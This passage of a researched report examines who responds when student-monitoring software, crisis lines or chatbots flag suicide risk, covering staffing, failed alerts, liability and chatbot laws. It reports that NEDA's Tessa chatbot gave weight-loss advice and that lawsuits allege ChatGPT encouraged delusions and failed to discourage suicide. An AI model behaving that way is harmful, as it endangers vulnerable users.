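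If the figures are right, reviewing the 23 most confident flags on this account, at 15 minutes each, would have taken less than six hours over seven months, and a single one might have led a reviewer to look at the rest. Doing the same for every ChatGPT user would take a very large team, by the earlier estimate. A smaller team could use the number of flags per account to decide where to look first. By the family's figures, a rule that sent any account with ten flags in a week to a reviewer would have identified this one by April. Scores for single messages are less dependable, since the last image he uploaded allegedly scored 0 percent for self-harm risk.

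OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer, it called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chats showed ChatGPT hadn't caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said Raine had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. A longer version of the article in Claims Journal (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times." He had also written that he reached out to people around him and they ignored him.

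The two sides disagree about what caused his death, but both describe software that responded to signs of danger many times. More than 100 referrals would be a good record for a system designed only to make referrals, but a staffed service could have sent the conversation to a person each time. Nobody can know whether a phone call to his parents would have saved him.

No trial has tested these claims, and the litigation could take years. In January, the Superior Court of California (2026) heard a petition to coordinate *Raine* with similar cases from several counties. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that the judge granted it for 12 wrongful death suits and paused them until a trial judge was in place. In July, lawyers told the court that the number of suits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to Swift (2026),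 in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

### How much of the week a school can cover

A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five if vacation, illness and training take up 15 percent of their time. A counselor with a 35-hour school week covers 21 percent of the hours, and a smaller share over a full year because of summer and other breaks.

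| When someone reads alerts | Hours a year | Share of the year | People needed, before leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 school days, 7 hours a day | 1,260 | 14% | 0.6 |
| 35 hours every week | 1,820 | 21% | 0.9 |
| 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. every day | 5,475 | 62.5% | 2.6 |
| All hours | 8,760 | 100% | 4.2 |

How much gaps in staffing matter depends on when students write, and two companies' figures seem to conflict. When GoGuardian (2019) launched Beacon, it said that 80 percent of the notifications requiring action in an early deployment came during school hours. Sonar told Common Sense Media that 77 percent of its young users engage late at night or early in the morning.

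Both can be true, because GoGuardian counted notifications and Sonar counted people. If 100 students each send ten messages, and 77 of them send just one after 11 p.m., then 77 percent of the students have written late at night, but only 7.7 percent of the messages were sent then. Sonar's busiest times are after school and on weekday evenings, which suggests that its late-night figure reflects how many students ever write at that hour more than how much they write.

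The services also cover different parts of a student's life. Beacon scans school-issued devices, which students use mostly in class, while a student can text Sonar from bed. GoGuardian's figure predates the pandemic, when many more students began taking school laptops home. It also covers only notifications that "required action," and staff may have been more likely to act on an alert they saw while the student was in the building. Neither company defined its hours, and neither figure shows when the most dangerous messages arrive. At Crisis Text Line, most of those messages came after midnight.

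About a fifth of serious alerts come outside school hours by GoGuardian's figure, and Gaggle's share, for alerts of every kind, was about a third. At those rates, a district with 100 serious alerts a year would get 20 to 33 when the office is closed, or one every two and a half weeks at the lower figure. Few districts would hire five people to wait for so few alerts, so most need to share staff with other districts or put existing staff on call.

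### "The next school day"

Some districts let most of these alerts wait. BPS101's *Lightspeed Alert Response Procedure*, the written policy of an Illinois school district, requires immediate action on alerts that Lightspeed's software rates "imminent." A principal reviews "high" alerts the same day if they arrive during school hours, or the next school day otherwise. A high alert that arrives at 5 p.m. on a Friday can therefore wait 63 hours, or more than 16 days if a two-week break follows.

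The policy is at least clear, and it keeps the technology department out of safety decisions. But it depends heavily on the software's grade, which may be too low, and a person checks that grade only if the district has paid for human review. A district could reduce the risk by having someone spend ten minutes reviewing high alerts every weekend and holiday morning.

A service can also be short of people at night even when its staffing plan looks complete. Veterans in the US reach the Veterans Crisis Line by calling 988 and pressing 1. If a caller is in imminent danger, the responder stays with them while a social service assistant contacts local emergency services. The line arranged 60,551 emergency dispatches in the year to September 2025, or about 166 a day. Staff told the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general that shortages of these assistants were most common overnight and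 on weekends (VA OIG, *Review of Emergency Dispatch and Facility Transport Processes*, 2026).

The inspectors traced the weekend shortage to managers setting the number of assistants as a fixed ratio of responders. Calls fall more on weekends than dispatch requests do, so each assistant has more requests to handle. Suppose ten assistants handle 200 requests on a weekday, or 20 each. On Saturday, calls drop by 30 percent, so managers schedule seven assistants. If requests drop by only 10 percent, to 180, each assistant handles almost 26. In the inspectors' analysis, the responders' workload explained only about 27 percent of the variation in the assistants' workload.

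Each request also went only to the assistants on the responder's own team, because the teams had once worked in three different cities. One team could be overwhelmed while another had little to do. If each team were fully busy half the time, independently of the others, a request to one team would have to wait half the time, but a request to all three would have to wait only when all were busy, or one time in eight. The line merged the teams in January 2026. The inspectors found a risk, but neither managers nor staff knew of any delayed rescue or harm to a caller.

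### Full inboxes, old contacts and unanswered phones

Email is a weak way to deliver an urgent alert because the sender usually can't tell whether anyone has read it. GFSD's *FAQs on Parent/Guardian alerts about self-harm searches*, a school district's guide to GoGuardian's parent alerts, tells parents to check their spam folders and make sure their inboxes aren't full. A spam filter or a full inbox can keep an alert from reaching them.

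An alert can also go to someone who no longer works at the school. If 15 percent of staff leave each year, there is a 28 percent chance that a counselor the school named as its contact two years ago has left. The old account may still accept mail, in which case nobody gets an error message. This failure is plausible but hard to document, because the only person who could report the unread alert never sees it.

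The best-documented case of unheard messages comes from the Veterans Crisis Line. Federal News Network's *VA watchdog finds suicide hotline sent callers to voicemail* reports that the line received more than 450,000 calls in fiscal year 2014 and passed about 77,000 to contracted backup centers. It also reports that one of those centers sent 20 calls to voicemail and never returned them.

The inspector general had opened the inquiry after callers complained of being put on hold or sent to voicemail. One Florida veteran said the line had put him on hold repeatedly, for up to ten minutes at a time, while he was suicidal. Military Times (2016) reports that the inspectors couldn't confirm the complaints about holds because neither the line nor its backup center had tracked waiting times. A service that doesn't record when messages arrive and when someone answers them can't disprove such complaints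 or learn from them.

A failed phone call is easier to notice. In the Keene case described earlier, the principal called both of the parents' numbers and got no answer, according to Gaggle. He reached the mother only because she called back immediately and he could answer. A vendor or school calling from a number that nobody answers would have missed her call.

### A backup center that took no calls

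The VA inspector general's *Review of Contracted Backup Services for the Veterans Crisis Line* (2026) found that the department had paid about $11.2 million for almost a year of backup services it didn't receive.

The contract required a backup center to answer 10 percent of the calls that came through the contractor, so that its staff stayed in practice, and to take every call if the main line went down. In July 2022, a new subcontractor took over from one that had quit. It started the day before veterans began using the "press 1" option. What happened next was a slow failure that many people could see:

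1. By early September, the line's officials knew that the new center couldn't take calls because its computer system lacked the security approval required for veterans' data. An official checklist from 2019 had wrongly said that no approval was necessary.
2. In November, a senior official told colleagues that the center was at least one to two years from providing the service. The group discussed stopping work or changing the contract but did neither.
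3. In March 2023, the line's director approved another year, and the official monitoring the contract rated the contractor's performance satisfactory.
4. In June 2023, the department ended the backup service and agreed to pay $677,575 in settlement costs.

Call data for the whole period show two calls to the new center. Both came in August 2022 and probably went unanswered. The contracting officer said he was waiting for the line's officials to decide. His division chief said nobody had formally told the contracting staff that the service was missing.

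The line had some backup because it had started building its own system, which was minimally working by May 2022. The contracted center might have struggled even with its security approval. It planned to have 92 responders but never reached that number, while about 600 people a month had been answering calls on the main line. Even with all 92, it would have had to take everyone's calls in a full outage with about 15 percent of the usual staff. The inspectors examined contracts and payments, not what happened to callers.

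### Too many alerts to read carefully

A school official interviewed by EdTech Magazine (2025) said the district can receive more than 2,000 alerts in an average week. The official said "the alert fatigue is real" and that the district soon learned its IT staff weren't equipped for the work. With 2,000 alerts a week, one person working 40 hours would have 72 seconds for each. Spending 15 minutes on each would take 500 hours, or more than 12 full-time jobs.

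The district's students know that the software makes mistakes. When they copy lyrics into a document, some add a note asking the reader not to flag them. A hurried reviewer might reasonably skip anything with such a note, and a student who wanted to hide a real message could add one.

Staff in Lawrence, Kansas, were overwhelmed soon after the district started using Gaggle. At a December school board meeting, the superintendent said staff hadn't had enough training and apologized to them, the Lawrence Journal-World reported in *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. A counselor in Vancouver, Washington, receives three or four Gaggle alerts a month, according to Value the Markets. A counselor with that workload can look into each alert and call the family the same day.

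These accounts describe strain on staff, and none of them shows that a school missed a student in danger. But the strain could still lead to missed alerts. If ten of the 2,000 weekly alerts are serious, a reviewer who misses one serious alert in 50 when reading carefully would overlook one every five weeks. If skimming raises that to one in five, the reviewer would overlook two every week. NBCC (2025), the US certification board for counselors, warns that many schools lack the clinical staff and systems to act on alerts properly. More accurate software would help such schools. Sending fewer kinds of alert to the same person would also help, because a counselor looking for signs of suicide doesn't need to read alerts about swearing too.

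### When the service closes

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) had long run a helpline with a few full-time employees and many volunteers. In 2023, after the employees voted to unionize, NEDA announced that it would shut the helpline down, according to CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*. The helpline was due to close completely on June 1. Former staff said that NEDA had fired them illegally in retaliation.

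NEDA promoted a chatbot called Tessa to people looking for help. Researchers had designed it to help prevent eating disorders, a narrower job than the helpline's, though news reports generally called it the helpline's replacement. Michigan Public (2023) explains that AI features added later caused it to give weight-loss advice, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Sharon Maxwell, an activist, described on Instagram how her conversation with Tessa had turned to losing weight. Gizmodo tested the chatbot and found that it failed to respond to statements as simple as "I hate my body."

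NEDA took Tessa offline less than a week after announcing its plan (Morris, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*, May 31, 2023). The replacement was therefore gone before the helpline's last scheduled day. NEDA could have run both for a few months and had helpline staff read a sample of Tessa's conversations. The staff would probably have found the bad advice quickly, and callers would still have had someone to talk to.

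The consumer apps Earkick and Youper disappeared from app stores in April 2026, while Common Sense Media was assessing them. Earkick had reported more than 250,000 users and Youper more than 3 million. Common Sense Media found that neither company notified its users, referred them to other care or publicly explained the removal. Youper disappeared shortly after the researchers sent their preliminary findings to all five companies, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove one.

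When the two apps closed, some users lost a place where they had been describing their distress, and there was nobody to refer them to. They didn't lose a responder, because neither app had staff who could call a user's family. Common Sense Media points out that a hospital can't close a psychiatric unit without a transition plan, and it wants similar rules for apps. Even without a rule, a company could show a closing message for 30 days, with a crisis number and a way to save a safety plan. Schools face a smaller version of this problem whenever they let a contract lapse, especially in June, when students also lose daily contact with their counselors.

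### Why missed school alerts are hard to find

No public report appears to document a student's death after a school failed to read an alert. That is weak evidence that no such death has occurred, because the people who know about a missed alert have little reason to publicize it. The district and the vendor hold the records, and student privacy rules limit what they can release. A family may never learn that the software flagged anything, and the school may not know either if nobody opened the alert.

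Successes are much easier to find than missed alerts. Gaggle (2021) quotes a district official who recalled phoning a family at one in the morning after an alert and was confident that the call had saved a child's life. Education Week (2021) explains that the company's count of 1,408 lives saved in a year came from districts' reports, flagged content with a "clear and definitive" suicide plan, or both. An alert about such a plan could therefore count as a life saved even if the school had read it late. There is no matching count of alerts that schools missed.

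The failures at the Veterans Crisis Line are public because an inspector general can question staff, read emails and examine call records, and answers to Congress. GAO notes that it and the inspector general have been raising questions about the line, including its waiting times, since 2016. The line may look worse than school services only because outsiders have examined it. A school district could provide much of the same information without naming students by publishing how many serious alerts it received outside school hours and how long each took to reach a person.

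### How to keep an alert moving

An on-call rota is the cheapest way to cover nights. If six trained staff take turns, each is on call about nine weeks a year. In a district with 20 serious alerts outside school hours, each would handle three or four. Corsicana's quick response over a Christmas break and the call at one in the morning show that this can work, but vendors and districts chose to publicize these successes. Nobody has compared districts with and without a rota. Staff need pay for this time and a rule for swapping shifts, or the most conscientious person will gradually end up covering all the shifts.

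The rota works better with a deadline for acknowledging each alert, after which the next person gets a call, as in GoGuardian's call sequence. The company hasn't published how often someone answers. Without a deadline, all three contacts may leave the alert email unread. The contacts should also be unlikely to miss an alert for the same reason, such as attending the same conference or relying on the school's email server.

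Beacon's launch announcement offered schools another option, sending after-hours alerts to parents and emergency responders. These alerts reach someone who is awake, or at least in the same house as the student. But they bypass the counselor's judgment, so this option makes more sense as the last step than the first.

For a small district, the best option may be to share a crisis center. If the five people who staff one post cost a total of $350,000 a year, a district with 5,000 students would pay $70 per student on its own, or 70 cents if it split the cost with 99 others of the same size. If each district had 20 alerts a year outside school hours, the center would get about 2,000, or five or six a night. One person could usually manage that, but a second would have to be on call in case two students were in danger at once.

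Extra capacity has helped before. Military Times (2017) reports that an inquiry that year found more than a quarter of calls to the Veterans Crisis Line were going to backup centers. The Department of Veterans Affairs responded that a second call center in Atlanta had since cut the share, which had often exceeded 30 percent, to less than 1 percent. That figure is the department's own and doesn't measure how well the calls were handled. The later $11.2 million contract shows why a center should be paid for the alerts it handles rather than for being available. The contract's 10 percent rule was a good idea that any district could copy. A center that handles a few ordinary alerts every week is more likely to be ready for a bad night, and a week with none is an early sign that it may not be.

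If no one will read a message until morning, the service should tell the user. A school could show this notice outside staffed hours: "No one at school will see this before 8 a.m. on Monday. You can call or text 988 now." Similarly, when a student sends more than 60 messages in three hours, Alongside closes the chat and directs the student to 988 or 911 if they need help.

No study seems to have directly tested whether such notices lead people to get help sooner. They might discourage some students from writing at all. But a student who believes that a counselor is reading may wait for a reply instead of calling a line that answers about nine in ten calls. The notices are also true, and students who find out that nobody was reading may not trust the school's next promise.

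Finally, a school can send itself a test alert. Common Sense Media advises schools to ask vendors for evidence that they have tested their crisis procedures, and parents to ask what happens after hours. A useful test follows the same route as a real alert, arrives at an inconvenient time and ends only when a person confirms receiving it. The first test would reveal a full inbox or a contact who left last year, but intermittent faults take longer to find. If one alert in ten goes unanswered, 12 monthly tests have a 72 percent chance of catching at least one failure (1 − 0.9¹²), and a year of weekly tests has a more than 99 percent chance. Staff should know that tests happen but not when, and whoever runs them needs to cancel any call to the police that a test triggers.

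## Who is responsible for an unanswered flag

A flag can pass through a vendor, a school district and a counselor before it reaches a family, and any of them can leave it unanswered. Most US lawsuits over a student's suicide allege negligence, so the family has to prove that the defendant owed the student a duty of care, breached it and caused the harm.

A legal duty to answer a flag is often hard to establish, because US law generally doesn't require people to rescue someone from a danger they didn't create. Grey (2023), in *The Mental Health Crisis on Campus*, describes two exceptions. One is a special relationship in which one side depends on the other, as a prisoner depends on a jailer. The other is a voluntary undertaking, in which someone who starts to help must do so with reasonable care. Grey writes about universities, but the second exception could apply to anyone who offers to watch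 for danger. If a school tells parents it monitors accounts around the clock, they may watch less closely, and their reliance on the school would strengthen a lawsuit against it.

| | Where a duty can come from | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | Its contract, and any promise to review alerts or make calls | Terms that leave the response to the district |
| School district | Its relationship with students, and its own policies | Government immunity, and the need to prove causation |
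| Counselor | Professional standards, school policy and child abuse reporting laws | Immunity for public employees, usually with exceptions for reckless conduct |
| Crisis line | Its offer to help, and the rules of its network | Legal protection for good-faith decisions in some states |
| Chatbot company | State chatbot laws, consumer protection law and product liability | Laws that require only a referral |

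### What vendors leave to the district

Gaggle's *Service Level Agreement* (2026), updated on November 17, states that the company "does not guarantee immediate intervention or real-time response." The district must keep its emergency contacts current and make sure staff act on alerts. If a contact leaves and the district doesn't update the list, the agreement makes the district responsible for the resulting delay. GoGuardian's terms, described earlier, also leave the response to the school.

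Gaggle guarantees that its services will be available 99.5 percent of the time each month. That allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month, not counting maintenance and emergencies. But the guarantee covers computers, so Gaggle could meet it even if nobody at the school opened any alerts that month.

Gaggle takes on more responsibility when schools are closed. The new wording of its agreement commits staff to alerting "designated local authorities" about incidents after hours, on weekends or during school breaks, and says they "may" contact parents. In 2021, the company described the police as a last resort after three failed attempts to reach the school. The agreement covers only the services a district has bought, so a district should check whether it has bought this one and which authorities it has designated.

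These terms don't fully protect a vendor from a family's lawsuit. GoGuardian describes its agreement as a contract with the school, and a student hasn't signed it, so the disclaimers mostly determine what the district can demand from the vendor. A court would still have to decide whether the vendor owed the student any duty, and a vendor that had promised to phone someone at night would have a harder time arguing that it owed none.

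### Whether an alert creates a duty to act

*Eisel v. Board of Education*, a 1991 Maryland case, is the best-known ruling that a warning can create a duty. According to the American School Counselor Association's *Suicide*, two counselors asked a student about suicidal statements she had reportedly made, which she denied making. The counselors told neither her parents nor the school's administrators, and she died soon afterward. Maryland's highest court held that school counselors have a duty to use reasonable means to try to prevent a suicide once they are on notice of a student's suicidal intent.

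An alert that a counselor has read is much like the warning in *Eisel*, but the case is harder when nobody has opened the alert. In a 2018 ruling about a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the top court in Massachusetts said that a university can have a duty to act if it has actual knowledge of a student's recent suicide attempt or stated plans. The university won that case. CommonWealth Beacon explains that the student was 25, lived off campus and had kept his mental health separate from his academic life.

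If courts applied the same standard to schools, a district could argue that no one knew the contents of an unread email. A family could reply that the district bought the software to learn about such messages and chose who would receive them. In some negligence cases, courts also ask what a defendant should have known. The family seems to have the better argument, since otherwise a district could protect itself by not reading its email.

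No published ruling appears to have decided who is responsible for an unanswered flag, or to have depended on a monitoring alert that a school failed to answer. The case with the closest set of defendants is *Silagyi v. Independent School District No. 12* (2023), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma. An estate sued the Edmond school district, Gaggle, iboss (a web filtering company) and a licensed counselor, among others. But the motion before the court in June 2023 came from the district's side, not from Gaggle.

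Even where a duty exists, a family has to show that the school's response was unreasonable. Grey expects cost-benefit analysis to influence whether a university is negligent for failing to adopt new technology. Courts often express the idea with a simple inequality. A precaution is reasonable to require if its cost, B, is less than the chance that it prevents a loss, P, times the size of that loss, L:

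B < P × L

Suppose an on-call rota costs a district $30,000 a year and has a 1 in 200 chance of preventing a death that year. US agencies often value a life at about $13 million in cost-benefit analyses. At that value, the expected benefit is $65,000, so the rota is worth requiring. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected benefit is $13,000, which is less than the rota costs. Nobody has measured the real chance, so those for and against requiring a rota would both have to rely on estimates.

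### Why families often lose anyway

Public schools usually have some immunity from negligence suits, which can protect them even when a staff member knew about the danger. In 2018, a high school student in Massachusetts told a school social worker that she feared her boyfriend would hurt himself. The social worker promised to contact his parents and met with him, but never told them. He died six weeks later. His girlfriend said she would have told his parents herself if the social worker hadn't promised to.

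His mother sued, and in 2023 the state's appeals court ruled that the district was immune. State law allows such a claim only if a public employee did something that caused the dangerous situation. The court considered the broken promise and the silence "negligent omissions, and not acts of intervention," CommonWealth Beacon reports. The court said the argument that schools have a special relationship with students "may have some force" but didn't decide the point. An unanswered alert is also an omission, so a Massachusetts family suing over one would face the same obstacle.

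The case closest to school monitoring comes from Cleveland, Ohio, where an 11-year-old died in 2022 after allegedly watching harmful videos on a school device. His father alleged that the district had failed to filter content and monitor students' activity, according to *Appeals Court Dismisses Lawsuit Against Public School District* by Taft, the district's law firm. The trial court let the case continue, but the appeals court reversed that decision in June 2025.

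The father had relied on an exception to immunity that covers negligence on school grounds due to a physical defect in a building. According to Court News Ohio's *Eighth District*, the court rejected this argument because failing to monitor filtering software isn't a physical defect, and because the injury, not just the negligence, has to happen on school property. A missed alert about a student at home would meet neither requirement.

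California law also generally shields school districts from liability for students' safety off school property, including at home. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore, a law firm, describes a case in which parents blamed their son's suicide on bullying that his school had failed to stop. The trial court ruled for the district, partly because of this immunity, and a state appeals court agreed in 2021. In a later case against the Vallejo district, reported by Legal Newsline, parents could sue over the bullying their daughter had suffered but not over her death.

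A school's own written policy, especially a clear one, can help a family show what careful staff would have done, but it doesn't remove immunity. In a case covered by Good Morning America, parents allege that school officials saw their daughter's message about suicide a month before she died. The school's policy at the time allegedly required officials to tell parents "as soon as possible" about a student's suicidal intentions. The district declined to comment on the pending suit.

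### What the counselor has to do

Carolyn Stone, who chaired the ethics committee of the US school counselors' association, wrote *Assessments and Third-Party Software Alerts for Suicide Ideation* (2018) after hearing from a counselor who had arrived at work to find about a dozen alerts, some of them 14 hours old. Stone says that counselors must call a student's parents if there is even a remote possibility of suicide. She warns them not to rely on a student's denial or tell parents that the risk is low. She adds that a counselor who relies on an assessment and doesn't alert the parents could be reckless enough to lose immunity.

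This is a professional standard, and courts don't have to adopt it. It also creates a lot of work when the software raises many false alarms. Stone wants vendors to alert parents directly and keep counselors out of the process. That would remove the 14-hour wait, but it would leave parents to handle a crisis without a trained person. It would also send them the alert even when a parent is abusive.

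Child abuse reporting laws offer another route in that case. School counselors throughout the US must report suspected abuse or neglect to the authorities, even without proof. A student's suicidal thoughts aren't evidence of abuse in themselves, but an alert may include a message about violence at home that requires a report, and a counselor who reads only the risk grade could miss it. Stone also says that if parents deliberately refuse to get help for a suicidal child, the counselor should contact them again and report the case as neglect.

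Student privacy law rarely gives a school a good reason not to tell anyone about a flag. Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), parents can generally see the school records of a child under 18, so a counselor doesn't need an exception to call them. An exception for health and safety emergencies lets the school inform others, such as a hospital or the police, if they need the information to protect someone. To use it, the school has to identify an "articulable and significant threat," meaning a serious danger that it can explain. If the school had a rational basis for its decision at the time, the US Department of Education won't substitute its own judgment.

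The exception permits disclosure but doesn't require it. It depends on a judgment about the particular threat, so it's a weak basis for sending every weekend alert to the police before anyone has read it. A district could have another legal basis, for example if its own police unit counts as part of the school. The American Academy of Pediatrics advises schools to train all staff in student privacy and to tell families in advance who will have access to the information.

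### What a crisis line owes a caller

A crisis line offers help to anyone who contacts it, so it fits Grey's second exception well. Once a counselor has started a conversation, the line can't easily argue that it was a bystander. A court could also treat written rules such as the 988 Lifeline's safety policy as evidence of what a careful center does, even though they aren't laws.

Some states limit this liability. Washington State protects staff at its 988 centers from liability for certain dispatch decisions if they act in good faith and follow approved procedures. This seems a sensible compromise, because counselors who feared a lawsuit over every decision might send the police far more often. But such protection does less for a center that never answered, since nobody there made a decision.

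### What chatbot laws require

States have started to write rules for companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and can form something like a relationship with a user.

| Law | What it requires | Must a person receive the flag? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (2025) | A protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm that refers users to a crisis service | No |
| New York, companion law (2025) | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and a referral to a crisis service | No |
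| Illinois, therapy law (2025) | A licensed professional must conduct any therapy offered to the public | No, but AI can't provide the therapy |
| Washington, HB 2225 (2026) | A protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and a referral | No |
| Oregon, SB 1546 (2026) | A protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and a referral | No |

California's law took effect in January 2026. Companies must publish their protocols and, from July 2027, report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The state will then know how often chatbots displayed a hotline, but not how many users called it. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's attorney general enforces that state's law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

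A company can comply with the California and New York laws using a referral-only design. These laws still help with some of the failures described earlier, such as the app that told users to contact a crisis line but never gave them a number. Washington's and Oregon's laws are due to take effect in January 2027. Washington's law allows either software or a person to respond, so companies can choose whether to have staff handle escalation.

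Illinois bans companies from offering AI therapy to the public, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative work, but not to communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions or mental states. Read literally, the restriction on detection might cover software that scans patients' messages for signs of suicide, which could discourage a useful safeguard. The law also exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so a company may be able to avoid the law by describing its app as wellness support, even though suicidal people will still use it.

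Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition, but generally doesn't regulate low-risk wellness products that way. When its outside advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI and mental health, the FDA had not authorized any generative AI device for a mental health condition. A wellness app can therefore reach millions of people without the FDA checking what happens to its risk flags.

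### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Existing consumer protection law may apply more broadly than the new chatbot laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on October 14, Bernard and Hendrix reported. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

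The claims are pending. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

A state suing over misleading safety claims usually doesn't have to prove that the claims caused a particular death. The parents in *Raine* face a harder task, since OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused their son's suicide. A company's statements about human review could matter in a state's suit, because investigators can check staffing records to see whether trained people review serious flags as the company says.

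### England names a person in each school

In England, the government's statutory guidance, *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, tells every school to appoint a senior member of staff as its designated safeguarding lead. Since 2023, it has explicitly included online filtering and monitoring in that person's responsibilities. Deputies can do some of the work, but the lead can't delegate overall responsibility. Governors have to make sure the school has suitable systems and reviews them.

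The education department's standards for filtering and monitoring also make IT staff responsible for maintaining the system, and the safeguarding lead responsible for overseeing the reports and acting on concerns. In Greeneville, Tennessee, a network administrator handled a suicide alert, which wouldn't normally happen under these standards.

Under a separate set of standards, generative AI products in schools should alert a supervisor at the school if a student may have disclosed a safeguarding concern. In January 2026, the department added mental health standards, under which products should detect signs of distress, direct students to human support and flag concerns to the safeguarding lead. These standards go well beyond the American chatbot laws because someone other than the user is alerted to the danger. But they are guidance for suppliers and schools, and they cover educational products,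 not a chatbot that a teenager uses privately at home.

Under England's statutory guidance, the safeguarding lead or a deputy should be available during school hours in term time, and each school arranges its own cover for activities outside those hours. A school can therefore have a named person for every alert but nobody reading alerts at night.

Failures may be more likely to become public in England. News 5 Cleveland's *Parents, you need to know about this local lawsuit regarding school-issued electronics* compares the Ohio case with the 2018 death of a 15-year-old in England who had viewed graphic content. The school's network manager said its internet filter had not been adequate, and a coroner found that the failure of monitoring had contributed to her death. Coroners can establish what happened, though they don't decide who is liable. In Ohio, the appeals court ruled on immunity before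 any trial could examine the facts.

### Why clinicians face more consequences than apps

A therapist who ignores a patient's suicide plan can face a malpractice suit and lose their license. Common Sense Media argues that mental health apps face no comparable consequences, even though some present themselves as clinical support. It points out that an app can miss a teenager's suicidal crisis without anyone outside the company finding out. The two apps that closed during its testing didn't refer their users elsewhere, and a clinician who failed to do so could be brought before a licensing board.

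Families can sue chatbot companies for negligence or product defects, and some states have set minimum rules for companion chatbots, so Common Sense Media overstates the case when it calls the market "unaccountable." But a large gap remains because most apps have no equivalent of a licensing board, which can discipline a therapist for careless work even if nobody can prove that it caused a death. A family suing an app usually has to prove causation, which is especially hard after a suicide. A company can therefore repeatedly miss crises and face no consequences until someone is harmed and sues.

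Making providers liable for every crisis they miss could lead them to stop looking for crises. A service that scans messages and catches 900 of 1,000 crises would be liable for the other 100, but it could avoid missing any flags by not scanning at all. Stone reports that some districts buy monitoring software and leave the self-harm alerts switched off. She thinks a district could conceivably be liable for that choice but considers the argument weak. Grey warns that adopting monitoring can expand a university's liability, although she doesn't think tort law should discourage monitoring.

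Liability could also lead to far too many reports. Cerebral's staff would accept 20 false alarms to avoid missing one crisis, which justified flagging any message with more than about a 4.8 percent chance of being a crisis. If fear of lawsuits raised the acceptable number of false alarms to 200, the cutoff would fall to about 0.5 percent, and a provider could rationally report a student with a 99 percent chance of being fine.

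The Future of Privacy Forum (2021) lists harms a flagged student can face, including stigma, exposure of private mental health details and needless contact with the police. More flags also don't help if nobody is free to respond. The Regulatory Review's *The Unintended Consequences of Self-Harm Monitoring Software* (2022) cites researchers who warn that identifying students at risk without other support "will, at best, lead to no results."

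Some districts already face lawsuits over how much they monitor students. In Lawrence, Kansas, students are suing to stop the district from using Gaggle and to win damages, alleging violations of their free speech and privacy rights, according to the law firm AALRR. Parents in Marana, Arizona, have also sued their district. Dunn (2026), in *School Surveillance of Student Speech*, reports that Marana uses Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly together and monitors students' online activity on and off campus. A district that reported every doubtful message to avoid being sued over a missed flag would invite more lawsuits over surveillance.

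A better rule would treat a crisis that the software missed differently from a flag that nobody read. Even good software misses some crises, and punishing every miss would discourage providers from trying to detect them. Once the software raises a flag, however, the provider has a warning, and making sure someone reads it is much easier than improving the software. The law could require a response within a set time and protect providers that meet the deadline from lawsuits over honest mistakes.

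Providers might then raise their thresholds to have fewer flags to answer. To discourage this, a regulator could have clinicians read a random sample of unflagged messages, with names removed, and publish how many crises the software had missed.

### Records that would show where a flag stopped

None of these rules would work without records of what happened to each flag. A school or company would need to keep at least the following:

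| Record | Who can keep it | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the flag, and its risk grade | Vendor or chatbot company | Whether the software recognized the danger |
| Time a reviewer read it, and their decision | Whoever employs the reviewer | Whether a person lowered the grade or held back the alert |
| Time of delivery, and every recipient | Vendor or chatbot company | Whether the alert went to someone who had left |
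| Time someone first opened it, and who | Vendor and district | How long it sat unread |
| Time and result of each attempt at contact | Responder | Whether anyone tried a second number |
| Time someone reached the student or family | Responder | The total delay |
| Outcome | Responder | Whether the danger was real, and what help followed |

Suppose software flags a message at 11:10 p.m. and the vendor delivers an email a minute later. The counselor opens it at 7:40 a.m., calls the student's mother at 7:50 and reaches her at 8:05. The total delay is 8 hours and 55 minutes. The vendor accounts for one minute and the counselor for 25. The email went unread for the other 8 hours and 29 minutes because the district had nobody reading alerts overnight. Without a record of these times, the family might blame the counselor, who was the only person they spoke to.

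The outcome of each alert matters as much as the response times. If a district records only how quickly staff close alerts, a counselor can improve the figures by closing them without calling anyone.

Some of these records already exist. GoGuardian asks whoever takes responsibility for an alert to record what they did, and Gaggle gives districts a dashboard for tracking incidents. When a school uses FERPA's emergency exception, it also has to record the threat and who received the information. But in 2021, Gaggle said it deleted a district's incident data when their relationship ended, which could happen before a family knew to ask about it. A district should save its own copy of the times and outcomes before it changes vendors. It can leave out the student's original message, which is the most private part and isn't needed to measure the delay.

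Districts may hesitate to keep such detailed records because a family's lawyer could use them in court. The records could also protect a counselor who called three numbers within ten minutes and reached nobody. A state could encourage honest record-keeping by collecting the times without students' names and publishing them by district, as the federal government already does with 988 answer rates by state.
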